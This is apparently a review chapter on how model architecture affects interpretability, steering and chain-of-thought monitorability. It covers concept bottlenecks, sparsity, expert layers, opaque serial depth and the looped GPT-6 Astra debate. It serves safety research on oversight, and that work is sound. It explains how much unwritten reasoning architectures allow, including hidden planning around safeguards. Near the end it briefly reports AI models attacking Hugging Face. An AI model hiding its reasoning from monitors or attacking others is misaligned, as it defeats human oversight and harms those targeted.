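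Modeling language seemed to require far more dimensions than this. Godey and colleagues made a table of next-token probabilities after every four-token sequence in a dataset, then looked for the best approximation of the table at a given rank, or number of dimensions. They needed 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions to halve the error, and 10,000 to 15,000 to make it negligible.

Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, got a more favourable result. He took about 84,000 pieces of text from Pythia's training data and counted which tokens followed each one. He then fitted a table of scores with rank 2,560, the width of Pythia 2.8B, without using a transformer. After the softmax, these scores matched the counts far better than even the largest trained Pythia models did. For these texts, something other than the output rank was therefore limiting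 the models. Izzo cautions that the fit might be worse on a larger sample, since Pythia made about 300 billion predictions during training.

The two results are compatible because Godey and colleagues approximated the probabilities, while Izzo approximated the scores before the softmax. A low-rank table of scores can produce a high-rank table of probabilities. Two dimensions are enough to give any chosen token a probability close to 1. If the tokens' rows in W point in different directions around a circle, a long vector h that points in the same direction as one row gives that row's token by far the highest score.

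### Does the output matrix slow down training?

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, argue that the output matrix W is harmful mainly during training. The gradient g with respect to the token scores has V numbers, one for each token. Backpropagation multiplies g by Wᵀ, so the earlier layers receive only d numbers, where d is the model's width. In five model families, 95% to 99% of the gradient's length lay in directions that this multiplication removes.

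Godey and Artzi then trained eight models, each with six layers and a width of 4,096, but with output matrices of rank 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the lowest-rank model had after 11 billion, or about one-sixteenth as many. Even the step from rank 2,048 to 4,096 raised the average benchmark score by 0.55 points.

Reducing the rank of the output matrix limits both the scores the model can produce and the gradient it sends back. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, separated these effects in a model with six layers, a width of 96 and 2.26 million parameters. Halving the rank of the gradient alone raised the loss by 0.06, while halving the rank of the output matrix raised it by 0.18. Much of the harm in Godey and Artzi's earlier experiment may therefore come from the limited scores, although their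 model was far larger, with about 2 billion parameters.

Murugan also found that the part of the gradient that never reaches the earlier layers is still useful because it trains the output matrix. Removing it from that matrix's updates raised the loss by 0.63 in an even smaller model. He concludes that the compression is real but that nobody has shown it to be a harmful bottleneck.

They also disagree about a made-up language in which every text repeats a single symbol. Godey and Artzi's model failed to learn it when there were 131,072 symbols, although each symbol appeared about 300 times. Murugan points out that each text was 64 tokens long, so the model saw only about five separate texts per symbol. The failure could be due to too few examples.

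Designers can also try to avoid the bottleneck. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) adds a second route for predictions and gradients that is less restricted than the output matrix.

Most current models have widths of 4,096 or more, well above the 1,000-dimension threshold. It matters more in experiments that compare models of different widths and depths. The output matrix could make a deep model with a width of 512 do worse than a shallow one with a width of 1,024, even if the extra layers were helping.

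### Predictions that pass through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model has a layer whose units stand for concepts that people can name. The first part of the model estimates how strongly each concept is present, and the rest makes its prediction from those estimates. A person can read the estimates, edit one and see how the prediction changes. *From Task Supervision to Natural-Language Rules through Global Explanation Spaces* (2026) describes several variants, including some that add the layer to an already trained model and others that use a language model to propose the concepts.

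In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), each concept unit contributes directly and linearly to the output scores. Suppose the unit for "medicine" has a value of 0.9 and its weight for the word "doctor" is 2. The unit then adds 1.8 to that word's score, and setting it to zero removes exactly 1.8. A developer can calculate the effect on every other word in the same way before making the edit. If a developer instead adds a vector in the middle of an ordinary model, all the later layers can alter its effect.

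Concept bottleneck models have often been less accurate than ordinary ones. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) attributes this to the concept layer, which doesn't capture all the useful information in the input.

*Steerling-8B* (2026), from the startup Guide Labs, applies the idea to a much larger language model, with about 8 billion parameters and 1.35 trillion tokens of training data. The model generates text by diffusion, starting with blank positions and filling them in over several steps. To steer it towards a concept, a developer adds that concept's vector at the positions that are still blank. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* shows the same prompt leading to text about five different subjects, and shows how to suppress a concept or combine several.

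Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) applies this to safety. A developer looks up which concepts contributed to a harmful output, such as instructions for making explosives, then suppresses those concepts while the model is running. This could be faster than retraining. But the company ran the demonstrations itself, on a base model that it had not trained to follow instructions.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an outside study, tested Steerling-8B and an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on medical questions. Steerling's concept layer has 33,732 supervised concepts, and its software lets a user replace the model's estimate for any of them. The study concluded that such methods could not correct the models' errors, even with nearly perfect internal representations. Turning a wrong medical answer into the right one is harder than making a text more medical, because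 the correct answer may depend on facts that no single concept supplies.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Guide Labs, 2026) compares Steerling-8B with open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of theirs. This doesn't isolate how much the concept layer lowers performance, because the models also differ in their training data and design. Training the same diffusion model with and without the layer would measure this more directly. Guide Labs also reports that capability and interpretability improved together as it increased training compute about a thousandfold, which suggests that the performance loss doesn't become unmanageable with scale.

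### Leakage

The values in a concept layer can carry information that the concepts' names don't describe, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a model has to choose between "plaintiff" and "defendant" as the next word, and it has a concept called "legal text" but none that distinguishes the two words. During training, the model could learn to set "legal text" to 0.90 before "plaintiff" and 0.91 before "defendant", and later weights could use the difference to predict the right word. Someone reading the concept layer would see a legal text in both cases.

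Leakage also makes edits less predictable. If a developer set "legal text" to 1 to make the writing more formal, the edit would also erase the hidden signal the model was using to choose between the two words.

A simple test is to round every concept value to 0 or 1 and measure how much accuracy falls. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (2024) cites several studies of leakage, including one that measures it with information theory. In its simplest form, such a measure is

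leakage = I(ĉ; y | c),

where c is the list of true concepts, ĉ is the model's estimates of them and y is the correct output. The formula gives the information that the estimates provide about the output beyond what the true concepts provide. If "plaintiff" and "defendant" are equally likely in a legal text, knowing the true concept leaves one bit of uncertainty. The values 0.90 and 0.91 remove that uncertainty, so the leakage is one bit.

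A layer with many concepts has more room for leakage. Steerling's layer has 33,732 values, about four times the number of coordinates in Llama 2 70B's residual stream. The layer therefore restricts the form of the information passing through it, but not necessarily the amount.

Information can also bypass the concepts. Guide Labs' software documentation lists a small correction term that helps the model reconstruct its activations more accurately. Researchers could test how much the model relies on this term by setting it to zero and measuring how much the predictions change.

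Codebook features are a discrete variant that prevents leakage through small differences in value. A codebook layer stores a list of vectors, called codes, and replaces each activation with the sum of the few codes most similar to it. Each code is either in use or not, so it can't carry extra information by having a strength of 0.91 instead of 0.90. Choosing 8 codes out of 10,000 carries at most about 91 bits, far fewer than an ordinary activation. A developer can steer the model by replacing one code with another. Codes can still leak information if a combination has a meaning that none of them has alone, and the layer discards anything the codes can't represent.

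### Sparse weights

Concept layers restrict what a model can represent at one point, while sparse weights restrict connections throughout the model. In an ordinary feed-forward block, every neuron reads from and writes to all the coordinates of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models at OpenAI in which most of these connections were zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. They also allowed only a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero.

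The models learned to write Python code. Gao and colleagues designed 20 simple tasks in which a model had to choose between two ways of continuing, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of units and the connections between them) that still did the task well. They froze every unit outside the circuit at its average value.

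The sparse models' circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same training loss. Removing a circuit from the otherwise intact model severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

The circuit for closing strings is small enough to describe in full. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value. The model then predicts the matching closing mark. The circuit's components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses nine of them.

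Understanding a circuit also helped Gao and colleagues predict mistakes. One model computed how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so they predicted that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

### What width does for a sparse model

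Width has a clearer effect on these sparse models than on ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues made the models wider while keeping the number of layers fixed, and got a better trade-off between loss and circuit size. Capability and interpretability both improved even when they also kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, so neither added depth nor additional nonzero weights can explain the improvement.

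Most of their models had 8 layers and a width of 2,048, which gives about 403 million possible weights by the usual formula. With one in 1,000 nonzero, about 400,000 remain. Doubling the width would quadruple the number of possible weights. If the number of nonzero weights stayed the same, each coordinate would have half as many connections on average, so there would be less need for one coordinate to serve several functions. In an ordinary model, adding dimensions also adds connections, and training can fill the new dimensions with more overlapping features.

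Using fewer nonzero weights gives smaller circuits but a higher loss, so changing their number moves a model along this trade-off without improving it. Gao and colleagues also used very small attention heads, usually of size 16. They report informally that these seemed to make each head's function more distinct, although they ran less efficiently on the hardware.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for training and use as ordinary models of similar ability. This is partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't fit into such blocks. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks, but only about 60 trillion with its other circuits. Gao and colleagues think better software could help, but that the method will probably never be efficient enough for the most capable models.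 They also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the method's creators calls the need to train new models a drawback they accept in exchange for clean circuits. A sparse model could still help developers control an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained pairs of small models, one sparse and one ordinary, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the change, and applied it to the ordinary model. This sharply raised the ordinary model's probability of producing the other mark. A second edit, concerning whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

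This method steers the model with a vector chosen from a circuit that people can inspect. Gao and colleagues suggest training such a sparse partner only on an important area, such as deception or refusal, which would take fewer resources than covering everything a large model can do. They have not yet tested this.

### Are the small circuits real?

A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found that sparse models also usually had smaller circuits in tasks with ordinary English sentences. The difference was clear in two of the three tasks and weak in the third. But some circuits did not describe what the full model was doing.

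In one test, the model had to continue sentences with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, a nonsense task it had no reason to have learned. The search still found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time. The corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 units. By removing enough of a network, the search can apparently create a behaviour the network did not have.

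Another test used sentences with two names, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. In the examples used to find the circuits, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. Many of the circuits did this and failed when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 in those cases, so it must have used a better method.

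Gao and colleagues replaced removed units with average values, while the replication set them to zero. Using zeros gave smaller circuits but, according to the replication paper, may also have made them less accurate descriptions of the model. The paper's criticism applies to the search for circuits, not to sparse training itself.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by studying one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero and found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed a rule for when the weight matters, such as "after verbs of speaking". To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it did not. The first had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and the second no more than 25%.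 The rule also had to work on text the language model had not been given.

| Model | Type | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' code model | Sparse | 15.0% |
| Model of children's stories | Sparse | 9.6% |
| Model of children's stories | Ordinary | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M | Ordinary | 0.4% |

The two story models are the best comparison because they have the same architecture. Sparse training raised the share of understandable weights about sixfold, though most nonzero weights still had no reliable rule. The experiment covered only the feed-forward blocks, and it tested whether people could describe a weight but didn't test whether they could safely change it.

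### A few active neurons at a time

Sparse activations are a less demanding restriction. The model can keep all its connections, but only a few neurons may be active on each token. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained 35 small models on children's stories. Each model had five layers and a residual stream of width 256. They varied the number of neurons in the feed-forward blocks and how many could be active.

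A language model tested how understandable the neurons were. It described what activates a neuron, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in 20 other examples. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

| Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | None | 0.565 |
| 1,024 | None | 0.605 |
| 8,192 | None | 0.667 |
| 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

The last two models differ only in the limit, so most of the improvement must come from sparsity. Adding neurons without a limit helped much less. This comparison concerns the width of the feed-forward blocks, since the residual stream was equally wide in all the models.

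The sparse model had the same loss as the ordinary one with 1,024 neurons, so it needed eight times as many neurons to match it. By the usual parameter count, this means 68d² parameters per layer instead of 12d². Korznikov and colleagues also fitted the loss of all 35 models with

loss ≈ 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015),

where M is the number of neurons divided by 256 and K is the number allowed to be active. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer about 2.3 times wider compensates for this. A fit to such small models may not hold for large ones.

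The neurons also formed small circuits. In a story where hungry Jack goes looking for "something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of its original probability. Pushing the hunger neuron strongly in the opposite direction made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. The neuron was therefore readable and usable for steering, although the edit did not produce a sensible alternative to "eat".

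Korznikov and colleagues then trained an ordinary feed-forward block to copy one of the sparse blocks. Each neuron in the copy mixed about 150 of the sparse block's neurons. This is direct evidence of superposition because researchers already understood the neurons being mixed. In large models, they have to estimate the original features with a method such as a sparse autoencoder.

The neurons of ordinary models may be more useful than this suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that they could describe a model's behaviour with neurons about as compactly as with sparse autoencoder features. A neuron can have several meanings across a whole training set and still have a clear role in one task. Developers might therefore be able to trace and edit some behaviours without using a special architecture.

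### Expert layers

Many large models already limit which neurons act on each token. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small network called a router chooses a few of them for each token. This design is meant to give the model more parameters without a matching increase in computation.

Mixture-of-experts layers could reduce superposition inside the feed-forward blocks. Features that rarely occur together, such as terms from tax law and from organic chemistry, could use different experts and would not have to share neurons. But all the experts still read from and write to the same residual stream, so the features would still overlap there unless the model was also wider.

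Researchers differ on whether the experts are easier to understand. Gao and colleagues suggest that using different experts for different inputs could make features less likely to share weights, and they want to combine experts with sparse weights. Korznikov and colleagues cite evidence from 2026 that the active units in expert models still respond to several unrelated things. An expert with thousands of neurons is large enough for superposition. The design by Korznikov and colleagues resembles a layer with 8,192 experts of one neuron each, which suggests that much smaller experts might make expert layers easier to read.

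To compare an expert layer with an ordinary one, researchers need a measure of superposition that works for both. Shi and colleagues define one as the number of features a decoder can recover per dimension. The comparison must use the same type of decoder, data and allowed error for both models.

The result of comparing an expert model with an ordinary one also depends on the size of the ordinary model. Suppose a layer has 64 experts with 1,000 neurons each and uses eight experts for each token. An ordinary layer with 8,000 neurons does about the same amount of computation, while one with 64,000 neurons has about the same number of parameters. If the expert layer had less superposition than the 8,000-neuron layer, the reason could be that it had eight times as many neurons to spread its features across. A comparison with the 64,000-neuron layer would show whether routing itself made a difference.

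### Several residual streams

Widening a residual stream normally makes every layer more expensive. Hyper-connections avoid this by running several streams side by side. Before each layer, the model combines the streams into one vector of the usual length. The layer processes that vector, and the model distributes the result among the streams. With n streams h₁ to hₙ, the new value of stream i is

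hᵢ′ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼhⱼ + bᵢ f(Σⱼ aⱼhⱼ).

The model learns the weights aⱼ for reading the streams, the weights bᵢ for writing to them, and a small matrix M for mixing them. With four streams of width 4,096, it carries 16,384 numbers per token between layers, but each layer still works on 4,096. This adds few weights, but the model has to store and move four times as many numbers as with one stream.

Repeated mixing can make the streams grow out of control. If M made them 10% longer at every layer, they would be about 97 times as long after 48 layers. A later variant prevents this by requiring the entries of M to be non-negative and each row and column to sum to 1, so mixing leaves the sum of the streams unchanged.

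The additional space doesn't automatically reduce overlap between features, because a layer compresses 16,384 numbers into 4,096 when it combines the streams, and features can overlap again in the smaller space. The additional space would help only if the model kept different features in different streams and each layer read mainly from the streams it needed.

Steering such a model would also involve choosing which stream to add the vector to. If a developer adds a vector v to stream j, the next layer's input changes by aⱼv. With reading weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, adding the vector to the first stream would change that input seven times as much as adding it to any other. A developer might be able to limit side effects by using a stream that some layers barely read, but the mixing matrix would gradually spread the vector into the other streams.

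Ali and colleagues, Billa, and Wu and colleagues steered models with a single residual stream, so their results may not apply to models with several. Researchers could test this by training two models that differ only in the number of streams. They could then add vectors of the same relative length to one stream or to all of them, and compare the side effects.

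## How depth limits reasoning that is not written out

A developer can also supervise a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This works best on tasks that the model can't do without writing out its reasoning, and the model's depth partly determines which tasks those are.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

When a transformer processes a text, information moves up through the layers and, through attention, from earlier tokens to later ones, but never from a higher layer to a lower one. At layer 10, a new token can attend to earlier tokens' activations at layer 10, but not to their activations at layer 30. If the model computes an intermediate result at layer 30, only the layers above can use it, both for that token and for every later one.

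Written tokens are an exception to the depth limit because each token the model produces goes back into the first layer, so every layer can work on it again.

Suppose a prompt lists who owes money to whom and asks where a debt ends up after 100 links. A 32-layer model that follows one link per layer can follow only 32 links before it has to answer. If it writes down each name it reaches, it can follow all 100, and anyone reading the text can see each step.

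### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define a numerical measure of this idea in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They do not simply count layers, because it is unclear what counts as a layer. For example, an attention layer does more than a plain matrix multiplication, and a normalisation step could be a layer or part of one.

They instead break the network's computation into a circuit of simple operations, called gates. A gate either combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The depth of the network is the depth of the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function. Without the size limit, a giant table listing the answer to every possible input would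 count as a shallow circuit.

Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of computation between one point that people can read and the next. The readable points are usually the input and output tokens. The count starts again at each token, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning has the opaque serial depth of a single forward pass.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output:

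- Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a ReLU, which takes 2 steps.
- Each neuron in the second hidden layer multiplies four numbers by their weights at the same time (1 step), adds up the products (2 steps) and applies a ReLU (1 step), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by their weights (1 step) and adds them up (2 steps), which makes 3.

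The total is 9. Adding four numbers takes only two steps because the circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the results. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

The same rule determines how width affects the depth of a transformer. A layer's matrix multiplications add up about d products, where d is the width, so they take about log₂ d steps. Attention also adds up contributions from all T tokens in the text, which takes log₂ T steps. For L layers, the opaque serial depth is therefore

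O(L(log T + log d)),

where O means "at most proportional to". The table gives the bounds that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models.

| Model | Bound for a text of T tokens | Bound at maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

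The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. The length of the text hardly matters, since doubling it adds only 8 steps to the smallest model and 20 to the largest.

### Why width adds so little

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a formula that makes the effect of width easy to see. They worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and used slightly different rules for gates. For a standard transformer, they estimate the depth as

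L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ T + 17),

with each logarithm rounded up. Doubling the width adds 4 steps per layer, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total.

The next table gives the formula's results for three model shapes, each with about 1.2 billion parameters, on a text of 32,768 tokens. The middle shape is that of Pythia 1.4B.

| Layers | Width | Steps per layer | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|
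| 6 | 4,096 | 80 | 480 |
| 24 | 2,048 | 76 | 1,824 |
| 96 | 1,024 | 72 | 6,912 |

At a fixed parameter count, the deepest of these models can take 14 times as many unwritten steps as the shallowest. A developer who wanted a model to write out more of its reasoning could therefore make it wider and shallower, if the loss in performance were acceptable.

### What the bounds don't establish

All these figures are upper bounds. Finding the shallowest possible circuit for a network is probably intractable, so researchers write down one circuit that works and calculate its depth. The result depends on how hard they search for a shallow one. For Gemma 3 1B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues got a depth of 5,728 with an automated calculator and 4,490 by hand, while Sheffield and colleagues got 1,954.

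The calculator's figure is higher because it misses shortcuts, such as adding a bias in the same sum as the other terms. Sheffield and colleagues get a lower figure partly because they allow a gate to be any function of two 32-bit values. One gate can then multiply two activations by their weights, add the results and apply a ReLU. They also pack two 16-bit activations into one 32-bit value. Because the figures vary this much, they recommend that companies report a model's depth as a multiple of some open-weight model's depth, calculated the same way.

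A model may also use less of its depth than a large bound allows. The Pythia experiments suggested that many middle layers do similar work, so the longest chain of useful steps may be much shorter than the longest path.

The argument also assumes that some tasks can't be done in a few steps, but the debt example can. One layer could work out, for everyone on the list, who is two links further along. The next layer could combine those results to find who is four links along, then eight, and so on. Seven layers are enough to cover 100 links. If every long task had a shortcut like this, a shallow model would never need to write out its reasoning.

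Complexity theorists widely believe that some tasks have no such shortcut. The usual form of this conjecture is P ≠ NC, which means that some problems solvable in a reasonable number of steps will always need a long sequence of steps, even with very many processors working in parallel. One example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues is planning in a Markov decision process, where an agent chooses a series of actions with uncertain results. Their case for monitoring relies on unproven conjectures of this kind.

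Even if the conjecture is true, it only covers what happens as problems grow. It implies that a model of fixed depth must eventually fail or start writing out its reasoning, but we can't use it to determine whether 5,000 unwritten steps are enough for a particular task, such as planning a way around a given safeguard.

### Architectures that let information back down

Some architectures give the model another way to continue its reasoning, without written tokens. The table shows how their opaque serial depth grows.

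| Architecture | Opaque serial depth is at most proportional to |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L(log T + log d) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log d |
| Whole transformer looped k times per token | kL(log T + log d) |
| Latent reasoning for K steps | KL(log T + log d) |
| Permanent memory of activations | No limit set by L, T or d |

A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each token to the next, so its depth, measured as the longest path through its computation, grows with the length of the text. With 24 layers and 100,000 tokens, nearly all of the depth comes from the tokens. Some modern designs avoid most of this growth. Mamba, for example, usually runs recurrently, but Sheffield and colleagues point out that a parallel calculation gives the same result with only moderately more depth than a transformer.

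In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its final activation back into the first layer as the next input, without choosing a token. The best-known example is Coconut, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2024. If a model takes 1,000 latent steps before it writes anything, its opaque serial depth is 1,000 times that of one forward pass.

A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before producing each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model that can repeat a block of layers as many times as the user wants. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) adds loops to existing models. It argues that internal states can carry more information than tokens, and that extra loops, unlike extra written reasoning, don't use more memory.

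Looping, or running the same layers more than once, adds depth without adding parameters. Running 60 layers twice gives about the same opaque serial depth as 120 separate layers, with half the parameters. *From Growing to Looping* compared looping with a training method that deepens a model by duplicating its middle layers, and found that both help by pushing the model to refine its answer step by step.

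How a loop is built can matter more than how many times it repeats. In an ordinary looped model, the first pass over a new token can use only what the model computed for earlier tokens in their own first pass. Geiping and colleagues also proposed a version in which all the passes share keys and values. The first pass can then use what the model computed in the last pass over earlier tokens, without that information being written out as text. Sheffield and colleagues note that this makes the depth grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

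The evidence on expert models is mixed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used their calculator to get a depth of 4,096 for a design with 64 experts per layer and 11 billion active parameters, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They concluded that expert models are probably shallower than ordinary ones. However, the expert model had only 28 layers, and they did not compare it with an ordinary model with 28 layers. They also used a text of 512 tokens for the expert model and the maximum length for Gemma, but this matters less because shortening Gemma's text to 512 tokens would lower the bound they calculated by hand by only 128 steps.

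More recently, however, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used the calculator on the Gemma 4 family in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* and found a depth of 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters and 13,750 for the ordinary model with 31 billion. Having experts therefore doesn't guarantee a lower depth.

### What counts as a readable step

Opaque serial depth depends heavily on which points researchers treat as readable. DiffusionGemma, a version of the Gemma 4 expert model, is one example. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that mixes the embeddings of likely tokens.

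If those vectors are unreadable, the model's opaque serial depth is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the original Gemma 4 model. If they are readable, it is 23,571, or 1.1 times. The higher figure is for all 48 revisions, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16.

To find out which figure is more realistic, Engels and colleagues limited each vector to a mixture of the eight most likely tokens. This did not change performance on coding, maths and science tests, and neither did keeping only tokens with a probability above 3%. Most of those tokens were guesses at the final text at that position or nearby. They conclude that the vectors are largely readable, but warn that this might not hold for models with a different design or more reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results).

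Sheffield and colleagues propose a stricter rule that doesn't require any experiments on the finished model. Under their definition, an output counts as a readable step only if it meets these conditions:

- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- Developers have not added outputs without such a meaning, such as raw activations or a set of invented tokens.
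- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats its tokens as some other kind of data, such as a code for its own activations.

They add that training must not pass gradients back through the tokens, since this could turn the tokens into a code that people can't read. By this rule, DiffusionGemma's vectors count as unreadable and its depth counts as high. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that interpreting internal states will fully substitute for a written chain of thought, especially as models grow.

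Sheffield and colleagues call the resulting measure NLS depth. Across open-weight models, it correlates strongly with the number of layers, with some exceptions. Kimi-K3 has more depth per layer because it uses a form of recurrent attention, which they find somewhat concerning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high figure comes from a harmless calculation. Twice in each of its 61 layers, the model repeatedly rescales a small table of 16 numbers, which takes about 100 steps each time. These roughly 12,200 steps count toward its NLS depth even though the calculation has no learned parameters and is far too simple to hide any reasoning. They consider this a flaw in their definition.

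They also estimate that depth in ordinary open-weight transformers has risen roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth should grow by about 22% a year and double every three to four years. No open-weight model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000.

By design, NLS depth does not measure the quality of the written reasoning. A chain of thought can become garbled during reinforcement learning, or leave out the model's real reasons, without changing the depth. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because it lets a company calculate the depth before training the model. They considered requiring the reasoning to stay legible, but that could encourage companies to train models to write clean text that doesn't match the models' actual reasoning.

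NLS depth also doesn't measure how much computation happens in parallel. If many recurrent agents started exchanging activations instead of text, the computation hidden from people could increase enormously with little change in depth. The same researchers suggest also tracking the largest amount of computation that any group of models can do without communicating in readable tokens.

### A test where width mattered more

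Opaque serial depth measures the number of steps in a chain but not how much information each step can pass to the next. In latent reasoning, width determines that amount. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) tested whether width or depth helps latent reasoning more.

Small models were trained from scratch on a puzzle in which the model starts at one point in a network of links and has to work out which destination it can reach. Several links may lead away from each point, so it helps to keep track of more than one route. The models used a version of Coconut, which replaces written reasoning steps with latent ones. Each model in this table has about 15 million parameters, and the figures are averages over three training runs.

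| Layers | Width | Accuracy with latent steps | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 544 | 91.8% | 39.7% |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6% | 73.2% |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4% | 70.0% |

The wide, shallow models did best and relied heavily on their latent steps. In a two-layer model, the latent vectors represented both the correct next point and the wrong alternatives, which suggests the model was following several routes at once. The 12-layer model did almost as well without latent steps as with them, so it probably found most of its answers in a single pass.

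In another experiment, models with widths of 64 or less were too narrow to do the task well, and adding layers barely helped. At a width of 64, accuracy rose from 64.9% with two layers to 68.3% with 12, the best result for any of these narrow models. The parameter count wasn't fixed, so the deeper models did only slightly better despite having more parameters. But widening the two-layer model to 768 raised its accuracy to 96.7%.

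Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that width matters much more than depth for this kind of reasoning. Their results support this for shallow models, but the equal-parameter comparison is harder to interpret because width fell as depth rose. When they held width at 768, accuracy still fell from 96.0% with two layers to 71.7% with 12, which was no better than the 12-layer model with a width of 320. Much of the decline in the table may therefore come from the added layers, perhaps because deeper models were more likely to learn a shortcut. However, a separate 12-layer model with a width of 768 reached 91.2%, so the results also vary a lot between runs.

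Models that had already learned to predict text made much less use of latent reasoning. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and three other models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, to use latent steps to solve a version of the puzzle. Removing those steps after training lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, so the models had learned to find the answer without the long chain of hidden reasoning that the architecture allowed.

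### The case of GPT-6 Astra

Looped models became a public issue in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. That week, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra repeats part of its network in a loop. Looping can get more performance out of a model of a given size and reduce the cost of running it (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*).

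Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the AI industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the design "potentially reckless" and pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July. Other critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, also formerly of OpenAI, warned that other companies might take the technique further even if OpenAI did not.

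OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the reporting was confused. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, he said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also expected that chains of thought could become harder to monitor for reasons unrelated to architecture.

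Some of the criticism overstated what looping does. Astra still writes a chain of thought, although Kahn writes that a looped model's only readable output is its final answer. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, argues that repeated layers add hidden computation before each token just as ordinary layers do. He says that if a looped model writes less because it can do more internally, a larger ordinary model would also write less.

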